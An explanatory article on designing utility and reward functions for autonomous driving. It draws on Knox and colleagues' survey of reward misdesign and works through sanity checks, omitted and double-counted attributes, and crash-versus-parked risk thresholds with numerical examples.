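# Designing a utility function for autonomous driving

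## What a utility function for driving is

A utility function for autonomous driving takes a complete drive and returns one number, higher for better drives. Self-driving software needs a measure like this to choose between braking and changing lane, or between two routes, and developers need one to choose between versions of the software. Planning software searches for the manoeuvre with the best score. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, adjusts a program by trial and error to raise its score. In both cases, someone must first decide what counts as a good drive, including how to weigh time saved against the risk of injury.

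### One commute in numbers

Suppose a car drives its owner to the office, normally in ten minutes. The car's *policy* is the rule that determines how it acts in each situation, such as how long it waits at a junction before pulling out. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one complete drive. The same policy produces many trajectories because the lights and traffic vary from day to day.

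The *utility function*, written G, gives each trajectory its number. Engineers often build G out of a *reward function*, R, which scores every time step. The utility of the drive is then the sum of its rewards, for which reinforcement learning has the name "return":

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_T−1, a_T−1, s_T)

Here τ is the trajectory, s₁ to s_T are the successive situations, and a₁, a₂, … are the actions between them. Suppose a time step lasts one minute and the reward is −1 for each minute on the road, +30 for arriving and −1,000 for a collision, which ends the drive. A ten-minute commute has a utility of 30 − 10 = 20, and a sixteen-minute one has 14. Specialists in planning and control usually work with *cost*, which is reward with the sign reversed, so they minimize the total instead of maximizing it.

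The usual way to compare policies is by their *expected utility*, J(π) = E[G(τ)], which is the average of G over the trajectories τ that a policy π produces, weighted by their probability. A patient policy waits for a clear gap at the junction and takes ten minutes on 70% of mornings and sixteen on the rest, so its J is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 14 = 18.2. A hasty policy forces its way in. On 99 mornings out of 100 it arrives in eight minutes, for a utility of 22, and on the remaining one it collides in the fourth minute, for a utility of −1,004. Its J is 0.99 × 22 + 0.01 × (−1,004) = 11.74, which is lower than the patient policy's.

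Engineers can't observe J directly, so they estimate it by averaging G over a sample of drives. This works badly for rare disasters. Twenty trial runs of the hasty policy contain no collision about 82% of the time, and the sample average is then 22, well above the patient policy's score.

Lowering the collision penalty from 1,000 to 100, with everything else unchanged, raises the hasty policy's J to 20.74, which is higher than 18.2. The order flips at a penalty of about 354. A perfect optimiser will now select the policy that crashes once in a hundred mornings, though a weaker one might have missed it by luck. The fault lies wholly in the collision penalty. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same point, that even a flawless optimisation algorithm is only as good as the measure it optimises.

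The *discount factor*, γ, can also change the result, even if the rewards stay the same. It is a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the sum becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.99 and steps of one minute, the arrival bonus of 30 at the tenth step still counts for 27.4. But driving simulators commonly use steps of a tenth of a second. With steps that short, a γ of 0.99 shrinks a reward one minute away to about a quarter of one per cent of its value, and a bonus ten minutes away to almost nothing. Knox and colleagues report a discount factor of 0.99 for most of the driving rewards they examined closely. They also report one of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, which gives a collision five seconds ahead about half a per cent of its nominal weight. Researchers discount mainly because it helps deep-learning algorithms to learn. The usual view is that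 rewards should count in full when judging a drive that has a definite end, and Knox and colleagues compute all their utilities that way.

Not every utility function can be split into scores for individual steps. A bonus for a commute with no hard braking cannot be calculated from one step alone, unless the description of the situation records any earlier hard braking. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the general problem of whether there is a reward whose expected sum ranks policies in the same order as a designer's preferences over whole histories. For driving, Knox and colleagues mostly reason about G, the score for the whole drive, rather than R, because they consider the consequences of G easier to see.

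### The survey and the eight checks

Their paper was a collaboration between Bosch, the German car-parts manufacturer, and the University of Texas at Austin. W. Bradley Knox and Alessandro Allievi worked for both, Holger Banzhaf and Felix Schmitt worked for Bosch in Germany, and Peter Stone worked for the university and Sony AI. A first version appeared in 2021, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the final version in 2023.

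"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all that could be found, when the survey began, from the leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning. The other six came from respected venues closer to the car industry. The paper then tries to reconstruct in full the reward functions of ten "focus papers", a selection it describes as arbitrary. Only one of the ten thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive. Reconstructing the other nine required writing to the researchers for missing details.

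The reward functions that Knox and colleagues collected vary widely. The simplest, for crossing a junction with a partly blocked view, gives −0.01 for every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the far side. A four-second crossing without a collision therefore scores 0.8. Others combine speed, steering angle, distance from the middle of the lane and overlap with the pavement. The tasks vary just as much, and include driving along about 20 metres of road, following routes through a simulated town and playing a car-racing video game. Where a paper omitted the length of its route, Knox and colleagues assumed one kilometre, and they filled other gaps with similar guesses. They invite readers to try different assumptions, and expect the qualitative findings to hold.

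Ten functions, all from small research tasks and all designed before 2021, are a thin basis for a verdict on the whole field. They are enough to show what kinds of error competent people make, and to try out a set of tests on. The paper proposes eight such *sanity checks*, simple tests that can expose a flaw in a utility function but cannot prove it correct. A function fails them in these ways:

1. **Unsafe reward shaping:** it adds reward for behaviour thought to help, with no guarantee that the addition is harmless.
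2. **Mismatched preference order:** people agree that one drive is better than another, and the function scores them the other way round.
3. **Undesired risk tolerance:** it scores setting out above staying parked at a crash rate that people would refuse.
4. **Learnable loopholes:** a trained policy shows a pattern of bad behaviour, and the function turns out to reward it.
5. **Missing attributes:** an outcome that people care about has no effect on the score.
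6. **Redundant attributes:** two or more attributes measure the same outcome, which then counts more than once.
7. **Trial-and-error design:** the designer kept adjusting the function until the trained program behaved acceptably.
8. **Incomplete description:** the publication omits the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a drive.

In the version that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) first released, failing any of the first four checks shows a flaw in the function, and failing any of the last four is a warning to look more closely. The journal version also counts missing attributes as a flaw, so five checks identify flaws and three give warnings. On each of the first three checks, most or all of the functions they could test failed.

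The checks test different things. Preference order and risk tolerance depend on the function alone, so anyone can work them out on paper. The loophole check needs a trained policy. Trial-and-error design and incomplete description concern how people developed and reported the function, so two identical functions could differ on both. This matters when deciding whether a function is finished, because some of the checks have no definite end. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no other framework for validating driving rewards, but they doubted that people could apply this one by hand. Driving is too large a domain for anyone to examine every behaviour that a function might accidentally encourage.

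### Why the function is hard to write

Knox and colleagues give four reasons for the difficulty, and think they hold for most tasks in the physical world. Driving has many attributes, which are separately measurable aspects that affect how good a drive was, such as collisions, travel time, fuel use and effects on people outside the car. The designer has to find them all, quantify each one, and combine the results into a single number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the job similarly and reports that current work typically uses a weighted sum to combine them. A weighted sum is easy to write, but choosing the weights means deciding how many seconds of delay equal one unit of discomfort, and few people have a considered answer to that.

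A utility function for driving also has to account for the interests of different stakeholders, including the passenger, the taxi company, the manufacturer, the regulator, nearby cyclists and the residents of the street. How much weight each stakeholder gets differs between vehicles, and even for one vehicle in different places, because driving culture and values vary by region. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could write a separate utility function for each context or a single function that takes the context as an input. A single function would let a policy carry over to new contexts, but someone would have to specify how the context changes the score. None of the rewards in the 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues adapted to context.

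In 2023, Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a utility function conforms to its stakeholders' interests. From anecdotes, they gathered that designers commonly compared candidate functions by training a policy on each, watching it drive, and thinking about what in the function might explain the bad moments. But a policy can drive badly either because the function is wrong or because training has not yet found the behaviour that the function scores highest, and this procedure doesn't distinguish the two. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Knox, 2025) proposes a coefficient from −1 to 1 that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of drives, or of probability mixtures of drives, matches a person's. Computing it requires no trained policy or "true" reward for comparison, but it does require a person whose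 rankings deserve trust, so designers must still decide whose interests count.

The last difficulty is that designers are tempted to add *reward shaping*, which is extra reward during the drive for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. They add it because much of a drive's value becomes clear only at the end, and a learning program that receives one score after twenty minutes can hardly determine which of its thousands of actions contributed to it. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can also change which policy scores highest, and the designer may notice only the faster learning. The temptation arises particularly with step-by-step rewards, since a person who scores whole drives has much less reason to add shaping.

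### The open task

Knox and colleagues do not offer a complete utility function for driving, and they say they have not solved the problem. They leave it as the first of six directions for further work and set four conditions. The function should pass the eight checks, and its attributes should cover all relevant outcomes. It should also resolve the problems they met when they tried to define and combine three attributes (progress to the destination, obedience to the law and the passenger's experience). Finally, it should pass "any other tests deemed critical for an AD utility function", where AD means autonomous driving. This last condition is open-ended because nobody has listed the critical tests. They treat whether a learning algorithm could make any progress with such a function as a separate question.

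No publication found by October 2026 claims to meet these conditions. The closest is *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), which describes a procedure that non-experts could use to build a reward function. The procedure goes from a task's objectives to measurable outcomes and then to weights, which are fitted to people's choices between hypothetical drives. In the paper's driving examples, travel time is measured as trip duration in seconds, expense as trip cost in dollars, and collisions as peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The collision measure works as an illustration but would be a poor choice for a finished function, because an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian produces a high peak, while a car that hits the pedestrian without braking may barely slow down. Shi and Knox present their work as a method and report no complete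 set of attributes and weights for driving.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) cites the flaws that Knox and colleagues identified and responds by ranking the objectives in order of priority instead of combining them into a single number. In the CARLA driving simulator, the resulting program had fewer collisions than the comparison methods. This is evidence about how the program drives, but it doesn't show whether the objectives cover what matters. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) improves the safety term by accounting for risk before any collision happens, and uses it alongside terms for progress, comfort and traffic rules.

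Reward design in general practice seems to have advanced less than the algorithms have. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, still finds a wide variety of reward terms, commonly including lane-heading bonuses and steering penalties. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of how developers refine large driving models after their initial training, describes rewards computed from collisions, progress and smoothness, rewards with hand-weighted components, and rewards that a second model learns from human feedback. All of this is published research. A company that runs driverless taxis may well have a more complete function in private, but outsiders could not run the checks on it.

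## Which outcomes the function must cover

The open task is to find attributes that cover all relevant outcomes. Knox and colleagues name eight, seven of which are the first seven rows of the table below. The eighth, effects outside the vehicle, covers pollution and effects on the climate, people nearby and the public body that maintains the road. The units in the table are suggestions, and the last three rows list outcomes that Knox and colleagues leave implicit.

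| Attribute | Possible unit | Whom it chiefly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Progress to the destination | kilometres still to go at drop-off | passengers, taxi company |
| Time spent driving | minutes | passengers, taxi company |
| Collisions | injuries by severity, damage in dollars | everyone on or near the road, owners |
| Obeying the law | violations, graded by seriousness | regulators, other road users |
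| Fuel or electricity | litres or kilowatt-hours | whoever pays for the energy |
| Vehicle wear | dollars per kilometre | owner |
| Passenger experience | rating after the ride | passengers |
| Pollution and climate | grams emitted | residents, wider society |
| Damage to roads | dollars of maintenance | the public body that maintains them |
| Delay to other traffic | vehicle-minutes | drivers, bus passengers, cyclists |
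| Alarm to people outside | times someone brakes hard or jumps aside | pedestrians, cyclists, drivers |
| Noise | decibels at the nearest window | residents |

Delay to other traffic shows how much a single row can matter. In the commute example, the patient policy had an expected utility of 18.2 and the hasty one 11.74. The patient car waits six extra minutes at the junction on 30% of mornings. Suppose five cars queue behind it for all six minutes, and each minute of delay lowers utility by 1 for their drivers, as it does for the owner. The queue then lowers the patient policy's expected utility by 0.3 × 5 × 6 = 9, to 9.2, which is below the hasty policy's. But the hasty policy's rare collision also delays people. If it holds up 20 cars for half an hour, the expected loss is 0.01 × 20 × 30 = 6, which lowers the hasty policy to 5.74 and puts the patient one ahead again. A designer who adds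 an attribute therefore has to account for its effect on every kind of drive, including the rare ones. Stakeholders should decide whether a stranger's minute weighs as much as the owner's.

### What an omission does

If a utility function leaves out fuel, two drives that differ only in the fuel they burn get the same score. Knox and colleagues take this point from Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that leaving out an attribute "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. This is the basis of the missing-attribute check, in which a designer imagines, for each row of the inventory, two drives that differ only in that respect. If people care about the difference but the drives get equal scores, the attribute is missing.

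If an outcome has no effect on the score, an optimiser will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in an outcome that does. If the function counts travel time but not fuel, the car will burn three extra litres to save a second. Knox and colleagues give the example of a function that rewards progress and ignores passenger experience, under which the car may learn to accelerate and brake violently.

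A utility function can also include an attribute but weight or measure it badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such errors into three types, using a traffic example in which the true reward combines commute time with acceleration (included to reduce carbon emissions). In misweighting, the function has the right attributes but gives them the wrong relative importance, and a weight near zero has almost the same effect as leaving the attribute out. In an ontological error, the designer replaces one quantity with another meant to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of trip time. In a scope error, the function measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as delay on the car's own street when the queue extends into the next one.

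### The omitted-attribute theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses an abstract model to examine how bad the result can get when a utility function omits something people value. The model describes the world by L attributes, each scaled so that people's utility U rises with it. Resources are limited, which the model represents with a constraint function C that also rises with every attribute. Only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. A machine receives a *proxy*, a stand-in utility function that depends on fewer than L of the attributes, and changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

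They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the process would not have settled.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a two-attribute example that can be applied to a ride's quickness x and gentleness y. The possible rides satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither x nor y can be negative, and true utility is x + y. The best ride has both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. Optimizing a function that scores only quickness raises x to about 4.25 and lowers y to 0. If the service started with both at 3, its utility would fall from 6 to about 4.25.

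The second theorem concerns unlimited losses and depends on a condition called compactness. For any utility level u, the relevant set contains every state that satisfies the resource constraint, ignoring the floors, and is at least as good as u. Roughly, the set is compact if moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every u exactly when any omission can cause unlimited loss, meaning that for every u, every proxy and every missing attribute, a low enough floor under that attribute guarantees that full optimisation ends at u or below. In Neth's example, lowering the floor for gentleness from 0 to −10 raises quickness by only about 0.07, to 4.32, and reduces total utility to −5.68.

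The main condition for compactness is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds if the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. Their result also assumes that U and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never fall close to zero.

### Whether driving meets the conditions

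Driving faster has diminishing returns. Each further minute saved takes a larger increase in speed, and air resistance climbs steeply with speed, so saving the last minutes uses the most energy and adds the most risk.

The assumption about resources fits driving less well. In the model, reducing any attribute always frees resources for the others. But a car that jerks about at a red light saves no time, and smooth driving tends to save both energy and wear. A utility function that includes energy but omits wear may therefore protect the brakes anyway. Contrary to the first theorem's prediction, full optimisation would not reduce every omitted attribute to its minimum, though it could still reduce those that trade off against speed.

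Outcomes also differ greatly in how bad they can get in a single drive. A car can burn no more fuel than its tank holds, and tyre grip limits how violently it can brake, but it can kill several people. Leaving fuel out of the function therefore does limited harm per drive, while leaving out pedestrians could be catastrophic. This suggests working through the inventory starting with the outcomes that a car can make much worse and that people mind most.

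Neth raises two objections to the second theorem. First, high floors can prevent the damage. For example, a service that starts with quickness and gentleness both at 2 improves from 4 to 4.25 under the narrow function. Second, compactness excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, yet optimising a proxy can do harm under those functions too. A lowest value seems reasonable for driving because a single drive can affect only a limited number of people. The theorem would then not apply, even though the danger remained. The generally positive NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* records a related concern about whether the results apply to real settings.

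Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which a utility function with a lowest possible value can satisfy. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Comfort probably qualifies, because ordinary rides are tolerable and few passengers would accept the roughest ride the tyres allow, however much time it saved. Fuel is less clear, because a quick, safe drive that wastes fuel might still be an improvement. Neth's argument keeps the first theorem's assumption about resources and, like both theorems, covers only the end point of optimisation. A weak optimiser might stop while optimising the narrow function is still making things better.

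### Impact penalties as a fallback

If nobody can list every attribute, a designer might instead penalise the car for changing the world in ways that its task doesn't require. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a proxy that scores the included attributes correctly rises and falls exactly with true utility as long as every omitted attribute keeps its starting value. They concede that this is difficult in practice, because the machine must hold steady a large set of attributes that nobody has named. Earlier researchers had therefore proposed penalising change to the world as a whole, for instance by comparing the actual world with one in which the machine had never existed.

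An impact penalty for a car compares the road with the car to the road without it. Every drive makes other people wait or adjust their speed, so the penalty applies to driving itself. It also applies to good actions. Stopping for a pedestrian affects her journey and delays the driver behind, and pulling aside for an ambulance has large effects. Knox and colleagues object that impact penalties share potential problems with reward shaping. Both score something that often accompanies a bad outcome instead of the outcome itself. A heavy penalty favours leaving the car parked, and a light one protects very little. Choosing a weight in between requires some idea of how much the unlisted outcomes matter, and the designer lacked that information.

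Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep replacing the proxy so it always contains the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. Neth points out that this requires measuring every attribute as well as true utility. A more modest version is to stop using a proxy when outcomes visibly worsen and look for a better one. A taxi fleet operator could detect this from complaints and incident reports, but only after some people had suffered bad drives.

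### Counting the same outcome twice

Adding attributes to fill gaps can make the function count the same outcome twice. Knox and colleagues illustrate the redundant-attribute check with a function that penalises both collisions and the cost of repairing the car. A crash that dents the car would incur both penalties.

Counting the same damage twice can reverse a decision. Suppose a car that cannot stop in time must hit either a bollard or a parked car. Hitting the bollard would do $3,000 of damage to the moving car and none to the bollard. Hitting the parked car would do $3,500 of damage to the parked car and $1,000 to the moving car. The true costs are $3,000 and $4,500, so the bollard is the better choice. If the collision penalty equals all the damage and a repair penalty then adds the moving car's share again, the totals become $6,000 and $5,500, and the function favours hitting the parked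 car.

Deleting either penalty would leave some outcomes uncovered, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and other people's property, and the repair penalty also discourages driving that wears out the car. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to external objects, and repair costs for the car, then dropping those repair costs because the repair penalty already includes them. That leaves penalties for harm to people and animals, harm to external objects, and the owner's total repair bill. Hitting the bollard then scores 0 + 0 + $3,000 and hitting the parked car 0 + $3,500 + $1,000, which restores the right order.

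Removing overlap between attributes is not always straightforward. Two attributes may rise and fall together without being redundant. In a traffic jam, for example, the passenger loses both time and fuel, and these are separate losses. Conversely, a collision penalty that already includes the losses from closing the road overlaps with a separate attribute for delay to other traffic, although this isn't apparent from their names. The designer has to write down which losses each attribute covers and who bears them.

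### What published rewards include

In a 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, excluding terms that only help training. Of the eight attributes that Knox and colleagues list, these categories cover collisions, progress, time, passenger experience and the law, but not fuel, wear or most effects outside the vehicle. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise the rewards for consistently overlooking economic aspects such as fuel efficiency and cost.

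Coverage was incomplete even within the four categories. Nine of the cited works had no comfort term. Most traffic-rule terms dealt with basics such as staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit. The simplest safety terms penalized all collisions equally, regardless of severity.

The same rewards can also count an outcome more than once. The review lists a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, on learning to drive with parameterised skills, among the nine that omit comfort. It also lists the paper under rewards for reaching the goal, for distance travelled and for overtaking. Overtaking is useful mainly because it helps the car arrive sooner, so the same progress can be rewarded three times, with no penalty for a rough ride.

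*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 review of around 100 papers on work in the CARLA simulator, describes reward design as balancing safety, comfort and efficiency. The most common evaluation metrics it lists are success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score. None of these separately measures energy, wear or delay to other traffic, so researchers who leave one of those outcomes out of the reward are unlikely to notice the omission in their results.

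Some of these omissions are reasonable in context. Fuel hardly matters in a simulated test of crossing one junction, but it matters to a company whose taxis drive all day. Official measures cover even less. Knox and colleagues looked at miles per disengagement (when the self-driving mode switches off or the safety driver takes over), miles per collision and miles per fatality. Each covers only two of their eight attributes, distance travelled and a count of one unwanted event.

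### Whether a list can be complete

If people prefer one drive to another because of an outcome the function does not account for, that single pair of drives proves the function has a gap. Proving that the function is complete would require ruling out every such pair, including those that involve outcomes nobody has considered. Designers can search for gaps more thoroughly by asking residents and cyclists as well as passengers, and by reading complaints and maintenance records. If they find none, a gap is less likely but still possible.

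The open task asks only for "relevant" outcomes, so a designer may omit trivial ones. Neth offers a way to decide which are trivial. The loss from a proxy is the highest true utility available minus the true utility that the proxy leads to, and the proxy is worth using if that loss is smaller than the disutility of measuring and optimising true utility directly. In the example of the quick and gentle ride, the loss is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39, so gentleness is worth including if the disutility of doing so is less than 2.39. A designer could use the same comparison to justify leaving out noise, after estimating how much noise the cars would make and how much residents would mind. But designers can make such estimates only for outcomes they have already thought of.

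## Crashing, staying parked or arriving: tests of order and risk

A utility function can include every outcome on the list and still weight them so badly that a crash scores well. The quickest way to check for this is to score a few drives whose ranking nobody disputes. Knox and colleagues use three trajectories. In the *crash trajectory*, the car drives well until it collides halfway to its destination. In the *parked trajectory*, it stays where its owner last left it. In the *arrival trajectory*, it reaches the destination safely.

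The owner, the regulator and a cyclist on the route may disagree about much else, but they would all rather the car stayed parked than drove to a certain collision, and rather it arrived than stayed parked. A function passes the preference-order check if G(crash) < G(parked) < G(arrival). Knox and colleagues limit the claim to unexceptional circumstances, since crashing halfway out of a burning forest, for example, may be better than staying parked in it. A single pair in the wrong order proves that the function is flawed, but not how badly. People hold this particular preference strongly, however, so a function that reverses it is badly flawed.

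### Seven rewards that favour the crash

Knox and colleagues could run this check on nine of the ten rewards they examined closely, because collisions appear to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

The 2017 paper that introduced the CARLA simulator contains one of the seven. Its reward gives 1 for each metre of progress along the shortest route and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for the maximum amount of collision damage, and 2 each for driving fully onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues assume a trip of one kilometre, a speed of 60 km/h and a crash in the opposite lane:

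- crash: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501
- parked: 0
- arrival: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

Wrecking the car costs so little that a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress makes up for it.

A bigger penalty may not help. The reward in CIRL, a 2018 system for the same simulator, adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, a car that crashes at the half-kilometre mark has already earned 60 points on each of 300 steps, for a total of 18,000. After the collision penalty and another 1,000 for a second spent in the opposite lane, the crash trajectory still scores 16,900. Step rewards accumulate throughout the drive, while the crash penalty applies only once. A 2020 reward by Toromanoff and colleagues has the same problem. It gives up to 1 every tenth of a second for keeping to a target speed and subtracts 1 when the drive ends in failure.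 Under this reward, the crash scores 599, staying parked 25 and arrival 1,200.

Two of the seven failures are less serious than they appear from the scores. One reward was for a car-racing video game, where nobody gets hurt. The other was for highway driving at a minimum of 40 km/h, where stopping would be dangerous, so Knox and colleagues gave a score of 0 to not deploying the car. That comparison is right for an operator deciding whether to deploy a car, but that option was never available to the learning program.

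### From order to risk

Only two of the nine rewards put the crash below staying parked. But order alone leaves open how large a chance of crashing the function would trade for a chance of arriving. To measure that, Knox and colleagues use the *continuity axiom* from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose someone prefers C to B and B to A. According to the axiom, there is some probability p at which a rational person is indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble that yields C with probability p and A otherwise. With the three drives in place of A, B and C, the *indifference point* is the p that satisfies

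G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Moving the terms with p to one side and those with 1 − p to the other gives a simpler form:

p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrival) − G(parked))

The left side is the odds of success, meaning the number of arrivals per crash. On the right, the numerator is how much worse a crash is than staying parked, and the denominator is how much better an arrival is. If a crash is 50 times as bad as an arrival is good, the function scores driving and staying parked equally when the car arrives 50 times for every crash.

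The odds convert into a distance. For each crash, the car completes that many full trips plus half of the trip on which it crashes, so

km per crash = (odds + 0.5) × trip length

In the commute example with the original collision penalty of 1,000, a ten-minute trip scores 20, staying parked scores 0, and a crash after five minutes scores −1,005, which is the correct order. Driving and staying parked score equally at odds of 1,005 / 20 = 50.25 completed trips per crash, or about 508 km per crash for a 10 km commute. So although this reward orders the three outcomes correctly, it ranks even the hasty policy, which crashes once in a hundred mornings, above leaving the car at home.

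One of the two published rewards with the correct order is the junction reward described earlier (−0.01 per fifth of a second, −10 for a collision, +1 for crossing), from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues. With a time limit of 20 seconds, the crash trajectory scores −10.1, staying parked −1 and arrival 0.8. Setting out and staying parked score the same on average when the odds of arriving rather than crashing are 9.1 / 1.8, or about 5 to 1, so the function ranks setting out higher unless the car would crash in more than about one crossing in six.

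LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, has the strictest threshold of the nine. Its reward subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, 0.1 for every step in which the car changes speed, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. Knox and colleagues assume a trip of 40 metres that takes 29.6 seconds and includes 18.2 changes of speed, the averages for the system's best version. They stop the parked trajectory after 120 seconds. The scores are:

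- crash: −14.8 − 0.91 − 1,000 × ((40 / 29.6)² + 0.5) ≈ −2,342
- parked: −120
- arrival: −29.6 − 1.82 = −31.42

The odds are 2,222 / 88.58 ≈ 25.1, so p is about 0.962. The distance is (25.1 + 0.5) × 0.04 ≈ 1.02 km per crash, or one crash in 26 trips. The appendix of the journal version gives the crash score as −515.71 instead of −2,342, which leaves out the v² term and would result in only 0.20 km per crash. The misprint doesn't affect the paper's result, because its values of 0.9617 for p and 1.02 km for the distance both follow from −2,342.

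| Reward | Crash | Parked | Arrival | Threshold, km per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none, crash beats parked |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | none, crash beats parked |
| Toromanoff and colleagues (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | none, crash beats parked |
| Isele and colleagues (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 |

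### Where the threshold should be

Knox and colleagues compare these distances with the records of human drivers. All nine rewards have thresholds less strict than the estimated record of drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers.

Knox and colleagues built that benchmark from two numbers. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), American drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2014 and 2015, or one every 112,000 km. Knox and colleagues divided that distance by 37, Peck and colleagues' estimate of how much a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or more multiplies the risk, to get about 3,000 km per crash. They write that a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable under the LeTS-Drive reward, though the ratio from these figures is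 closer to 3,000.

The factor of 37 is the less certain of the two numbers. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* (2008), by the same researchers, found that drivers under 21 who drink have a higher crash risk than the separate effects of age and alcohol would predict, so a factor averaged over all ages would be too low for teenagers. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated a factor of 51.9 for male drivers aged 16 to 20 at a concentration of about 0.09, but only for fatal injury in single-vehicle crashes. Using 51.9 instead of 37 would lower the benchmark to about 2,200 km. The comparison also puts LeTS-Drive at a slight disadvantage, because a kilometre through a dense crowd offers more chances to hit someone than a kilometre of open road. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap, and a rate of one crash in 26 trips would be intolerable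 anywhere.

Knox and colleagues treat the human figures as very rough bounds on the risk that American society accepts. The law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, which suggests that one crash every 112,000 km is tolerable but one every 3,000 km is not. A designer who has chosen a threshold can solve the formula for the weight that the function must give a crash. The table assumes trips of 10 km and measures the loss from a crash and the gain from an arrival relative to staying parked.

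| Threshold, km per crash | Loss from a crash, as a multiple of the gain from an arrival |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 300 |
| 112,000 | about 11,200 |
| 1,000,000 | about 100,000 |

In the commute example, where an arrival is worth 20, a threshold of one crash per million kilometres requires a collision penalty of about 2 million instead of 1,000.

A higher threshold isn't necessarily better. The indifference point is the worst crash rate at which driving is still worthwhile, and a good driver's rate may be different. Drivers in their sixties had the lowest rate in the AAA Foundation's data, with 241 crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 668,000 km. If the threshold were a million kilometres per crash, a function would rank staying parked above driving as safely as they do. A company might want that standard for its cars. But a passenger whose car stays parked may drive herself instead,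 and the calculation counts the parked trajectory as safe only because it ignores this. The stricter threshold could therefore lead to more crashes.

The threshold also depends on what counts as a crash. Drivers in their thirties had 328 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles but only 1.20 fatal ones. If their record served as the threshold, the penalty for an average crash would have to be about 49,000 times the value of a 10 km trip, and the penalty for a fatal one about 13 million times. A single penalty for all collisions would therefore be far too small for fatal crashes or far too large for ones that only dent a bumper. A simulator that counts every contact as a collision also includes many that would never be reported to the police.

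### How the rest of the specification changes the order

The scores of the three drives depend on the reward function, but also on how long a time step lasts, what ends a drive, how long the car may wait and whether later rewards count for less. Changing any of these other factors can reverse the order of the drives even if the reward function stays the same.

The junction reward of Isele and colleagues could make crashing score better than waiting if it were applied to a street where a delivery van blocks the only lane. The reward subtracts 0.01 every fifth of a second, so a car that waits 200 seconds loses 10 points, as much as in a collision. If the van's driver takes five minutes to unload, waiting and then completing the trip scores −15 + 0.8 = −14.2. Driving straight into the van scores about −10, because the collision ends the drive and no more time penalties accrue. This problem doesn't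 appear in the original task because the time limit is 20 seconds, so the car never loses more than 1 point by waiting. To rule it out on real streets, the collision penalty has to exceed the total time penalty for the longest wait the car could meet, which is 180 points for an hour in a traffic jam.

Time limits also change the tolerated risk. Isele and colleagues allow 60 seconds instead of 20 at junctions with a blocked view, which lowers the score for staying parked from −1 to −3. If the other scores stay the same, the tolerated crash rate at these junctions rises from one crossing in six to more than one in three, as the odds against a crash fall from about 5:1 to 1.9:1.

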